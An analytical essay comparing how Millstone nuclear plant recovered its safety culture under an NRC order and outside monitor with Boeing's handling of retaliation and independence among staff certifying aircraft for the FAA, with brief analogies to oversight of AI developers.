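Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran Millstone's three reactors. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that from the late 1980s the company's workers made many complaints about safety and about retaliation against people who spoke up. Callan was a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

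The company knew about the problem. In 1991 an internal group blamed a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. A contractor reported in 1995 that the culture was much the same. In January 1996 another internal team found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. It also found that the earlier reviews had achieved so little because management had not carried out their recommendations in a coordinated way, and nobody was held accountable for that.

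Millstone already had a programme for employees' safety concerns, with three or four full-time staff, but executives gave it little support. Workers instead took an average of 42 allegations a year to the regulator, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996). The NRC confirmed many of them and cited the company for violations, but the company still handled concerns ineffectively.

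The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, writes that investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC all found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation. The NRC was more cautious in its order. It took the large number of defects coming to light at all three reactors as a sign that some employees had been reluctant to speak up. But employees may not have noticed some of those defects. The 42 allegations a year also show that many workers did speak up, though not to their managers.

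Retaliation can hide a defect even if it makes each worker only a little more cautious. Suppose ten people know about a faulty valve, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 11%. If fear lowers each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that nobody does rises to about 60%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who work together tend to fear the same manager.

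### The order and the monitor

All three reactors were already shut when the NRC acted on the complaints. The company had stopped one for refuelling in November 1995 and the other two in early 1996 after finding that safety equipment might not work. In June 1996 the NRC decided that none could restart without its commissioners' permission.

The order of October 1996 added the treatment of employees to the conditions for restart. The company had to write and begin a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an outside organisation to monitor the plan. The order set out how the monitor would work:

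- The NRC had to approve the monitor, whose members could have no previous direct involvement in the activities they would oversee.
- The monitor's staff could go anywhere on the site once they had met the usual access requirements.
- The monitor had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least once a quarter.
- The company had to respond to every recommendation.
- Monitoring would continue until the NRC was satisfied that the company had corrected the original problems.

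A worker could also take a safety concern to the monitor, who had to encourage the worker to raise it with the company or, failing that, with the NRC. If the worker would do neither, the monitor had to pass the concern to the NRC. The monitor had to protect the worker's identity but could not withhold it from the NRC.

The company let its workforce design much of the plan. It set up a task force of volunteers, including salaried and hourly staff, contractors and union representatives. The task force asked colleagues for ideas and recommended a new concerns programme, overseen by a panel of employees. It reported 90 days after the order, though the plan had been due within 60. The delay did little harm because restart was still more than a year away.

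The company hired Little Harbor Consultants as the outside monitor. In May 1997, Little Harbor found that the task force's plan was an adequate approach but did not cover everything in the order and lacked clear criteria for success. The company then revised the plan. Employees' knowledge of what had gone wrong at Millstone did not make them experts in measuring whether it had improved.

### Retaliation cases and the conditions for restart

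The new programme began badly. In July 1997 Little Harbor reported that the programme's staff were not following their manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in the programme. That summer, managers also disciplined people connected with the training department and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. The company later decided that its action against the contractors had been inappropriate and reversed it.

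Both cases raised fears of a "chilling effect", in which punishing one person silences others. Korbak says the dismissals at OpenAI raised the same fear. Little Harbor investigated each case independently. The company then created a board of managers to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. The chairman of the employees' oversight panel attended but was not a full member. The board could act before anyone lost a job, unlike the tribunals that hear British offshore workers' cases.

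The company proposed four criteria for restarting a reactor. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, managers had to resolve them effectively, the concerns programme had to handle those that managers could not resolve, and managers had to find and fix problems in departments where people were afraid to speak. Little Harbor rated the company against these criteria using 12 signs of a strong safety culture and a colour scale from red to green.

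Little Harbor's main evidence came from structured interviews with 239 workers in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998, drawn from every work group and department. By then, 88% of the people contacted who had used the concerns programme said they would use it again. In April 1998, Little Harbor judged that performance on all four criteria was good enough for restart.

The counts of complaints, which Callan reports, are harder to interpret:

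| | 1996 | 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerns taken to the company | 96 | 199 |
| Of these, confirmed | 53 | 109 |
| Allegations taken to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Of these, confirmed by April 1998 | 14 | 10 |
| Of these, still open in April 1998 | 21 | 24 |

Employees took twice as many concerns to the company in the second year as in the first, and the company confirmed about 55% in both years. This suggests that employees weren't just raising more trivial concerns, which should have lowered the confirmed share. The company decided which concerns to confirm, but NRC staff examined 18 case files and agreed that the evidence supported its conclusions.

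Allegations to the NRC did not fall, and in 1997 more came from Millstone than from any other nuclear site. Callan did not regard this as a sign of failure, because management was urging people to speak up. When the number dropped the following year, NRC officials cited that as a sign of success. Each interpretation is reasonable, but the number of allegations is a weak measure if officials can treat a drop as success without treating a high number as failure.

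The company's count of troubled departments or groups also fell, from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. This was partly because it had stopped listing a group if managers caught the problem early, so NRC staff warned that the number might no longer be useful.

The interviews may also be unreliable, because workers knew that unfavorable answers could keep the reactors shut and that their jobs might depend on a restart. The employees' panel, which had to approve the restart separately, had the same interest. Little Harbor could compensate by observing meetings and reading case files, but nobody could remove the incentive.

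Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations, and by April 1998 the company had answered all but four recent ones. Little Harbor had fully accepted 43 of the answers, accepted 24 subject to further monitoring, and was still evaluating 40. The monitor also needed supervision. Its first quarterly report did little more than refer to slides from public meetings, and NRC staff did not think it met the commitment to report in detail. Its second report was much more detailed.

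### Whether the recovery lasted

The commissioners authorised the restart of one reactor in June 1998, and it started in July. The NRC carried out two week-long evaluations later that year, according to *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (Travers, 1999). Surveys and interviews showed that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns, even though Little Harbor had by then greatly reduced its role.

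In August NRC evaluators saw no communication between managers and employees about a planned reorganisation of the site. The company then asked staff for comments and made what Travers calls substantive changes in response. This is better evidence that management had changed its behaviour than a good survey result, because managers gave up part of a plan they had already made.

Travers still saw "some fragility", and the NRC had not finished its enforcement case over the valve contractors. In *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* (1999), Diaz agreed with the staff that the company had sustained the improvement for seven months. The commissioners lifted the order early in 1999 on condition that the company keep using Little Harbor. NRC inspectors had returned three more times by the following year, according to an NRC transcript. A second reactor started in May 1999, according to NEAC,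 a Connecticut advisory council.

There is less evidence about later years. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) reports that an executive of Dominion, which by then owned the plant, said employees did not fear raising safety issues. His statement doesn't settle the matter, because executives presumably believed something similar in the early 1990s. But the recovery clearly lasted beyond the restart, when the company had the strongest incentive to impress the NRC.

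Keeping Little Harbor required a change to its contract, which barred it from working for the plant's parent company for 12 months after the order ended. The clause was meant to stop Little Harbor from writing favorable reports in the hope of future work. NRC staff did not object to dropping the clause, because they thought Little Harbor had been suitably critical and several local people wanted the firm to stay. That was sensible in this case, but the next monitor may expect a similar exception. An AI developer could put the same clause in its contracts with embedded evaluators, provided that the developer can't waive it later.

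### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its certification work to aircraft manufacturers. Boeing has had this authority since 2009. More than 1,000 of its employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the report of an expert panel that Congress required. While doing this work, these employees represent the FAA and must act independently of Boeing.

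That independence is hard to maintain. An engineer may spend the morning deciding for the FAA whether a test proves a part is safe, and the afternoon helping Boeing design another part. Rejecting the test may delay a delivery, and the manager who wanted it on time may influence her next pay rise.

The FAA has a practical reason to delegate. The View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) puts the agency's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. The FAA audits the delegated staff but could not easily replace them.

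In November 2016 Boeing surveyed employees about undue pressure. DeFazio and Larsen, who led a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX, report that 39% of respondents perceived such pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to The New Daily (2020), the 39% were employees who represented the FAA. These figures suggest that official reports would have understated the pressure, since many of the people who could have reported it were worried about doing so. The figures don't show how many gave in to the pressure.

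The congressional investigators also found several cases in which delegated employees did not pass important safety information about the 737 MAX to the FAA. AirInsight reports that in some of these cases an employee raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the agency, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address it. Whereas many Millstone workers had avoided their managers and gone to the regulator, these employees raised their concerns only inside the company, even though part of their job was to represent the regulator.

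### What changed after the crashes

Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing then made several changes that look impressive on paper. In 2019 its board set up a permanent safety committee, and the company opened an online reporting channel called Speak Up and put all its engineers under the chief engineer. In 2021 it separated management of the delegated staff from design engineering, and in 2022 it gave those staff an ombudsperson to advise them.

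From March 2023 to February 2024, the expert panel examined the results. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its report contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

Boeing employees didn't understand which reporting system to use, and many distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity. They preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Boeing also did not consistently tell employees what happened to their reports.

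Some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation. The same manager could investigate a report and decide the pay, promotion and discipline of the person who made it. A few delegated staff described changes in their managers' behaviour, or new assignments they had not asked for. The panel thought that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that some remained, especially in decisions about pay and how staff were ranked for layoffs.

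**Independence.** Some delegated engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also helped audit her work for the FAA. FAA staff said in interviews that their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated employees and the agency's oversight team, without consulting either. An employee who has risked her career by refusing an approval will be less likely to refuse again if the regulator then sides with her employer.

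The panel relied mainly on interviews and doesn't give the share of employees who were afraid. The lack of numbers is partly Boeing's fault, because the company provided none when the panel asked for measures of whether its efforts to protect the delegated staff were working. Some interviewees also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them guarded.

Boeing did tie executives' pay to product safety, but only weakly. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022, and employees told to put safety first might reasonably notice that their bosses earned the rest for other things.

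The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations and was tracking each one, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years.

### The return of the final certificates

The FAA had never withdrawn all of that authority. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs at the end of production, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. FAA inspectors issued the certificates instead.

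The agency first tried to return this task in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the government's inspector general found that the agency had used no objective criteria and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024.

The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks so the agency could compare its findings with Boeing's on the same production lines. After eight months of data, the FAA reported that the findings on production quality were comparable, and it returned all of the certificate work to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA (2026)).

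Alternating weeks is a good design because it removes many of the differences that would spoil a comparison between factories or years. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and may have been stricter than usual. Now that the trial is over, the FAA could test this by taking back the inspections for a few randomly chosen weeks.

The trial also didn't measure whether employees feel able to raise concerns. An inspector can record the same defects as the FAA even if a colleague in design keeps quiet about a doubtful test. The FAA says it will keep assessing Boeing's safety culture. Its announcement gives no figures on retaliation, trust in Speak Up or pressure on the delegated staff, so nobody outside Boeing and the FAA can tell whether the problems of 2024 remain.

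### Why Millstone did better

The terms of the insiders' work mattered more than who paid them. Millstone's owner employed the workers and hired the monitor, Little Harbor, and Boeing employs its delegated staff. But Millstone's owner could not dismiss Little Harbor over a critical report without the NRC's knowledge, and for most of its time at Millstone, Little Harbor could not expect to get more work by writing a favorable one. Boeing's delegated engineers had no such protection from the managers who influenced their pay.

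The disciplinary board protected Millstone's own employees against only some kinds of retaliation. It reviewed reprimands, suspensions, demotions, removals and dismissals, but not poor pay rises or unwelcome assignments, which are the kinds of retaliation Boeing's staff described. A similar board at Boeing would have missed much of the problem, so the company would also need to stop managers from deciding the pay of employees who judge their work.

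Outsiders could see far more of what happened to complaints at Millstone than at Boeing. Little Harbor and the NRC read case files, and they discussed progress with the company in about a dozen public meetings, according to an NRC briefing in January 1999. Speak Up is internal to Boeing. The expert panel's members had to sign confidentiality agreements, and the panel's work ended when it reported. Boeing's factories in Washington State, however, have a confidential programme run jointly with the machinists' union and the FAA, and the panel recommended extending it to every site.

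Millstone's owner also had more reason than Boeing to improve its treatment of employees quickly. It could not restart a reactor until the NRC was satisfied with that treatment. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, whereas the NRC's fine for its many safety violations was $2.1 million, a record at the time. Boeing lost the right to issue final certificates, but FAA inspectors issued them instead, so it could keep delivering aircraft while employees still distrusted its reporting channel. The FAA later returned the task to Boeing based on evidence of production quality.

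This is probably the most important difference, since the NRC had cited Millstone for years without ending the retaliation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because new managers had also taken over by late 1996. The concerns programme grew from three or four people to about 25. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Virginia Power, another utility, sent staff to coach Millstone's workers and introduced a manager responsible for safety. The threat of a long shutdown may have prompted some of these changes, but good managers could have made them without it.

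A simpler explanation is that one plant is easier to fix than a large manufacturer. About 2,600 employees and contractors answered a survey at Millstone in November 1997, so Little Harbor's second round of interviews reached the equivalent of about one in nine of them. The same share of 40,000 engineers would be more than 4,500 interviews. A few hundred interviews would be enough for Boeing to estimate the average level of fear, but they would miss small groups with a bad manager. The expert panel found that delegated staff away from Boeing's two main sites in Washington State felt less supported, as this explanation would predict.

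Size can't be the whole explanation, because Millstone was no larger in 1998 than when its managers were ignoring one review after another. Boeing's delegated unit is also smaller than Millstone's workforce. An outside monitor could interview a good share of the unit's roughly one thousand members every year, and the unit would need about ten concerns staff to have as many per head as Millstone did. The FAA could require both when Boeing's authority comes up for renewal in 2028.
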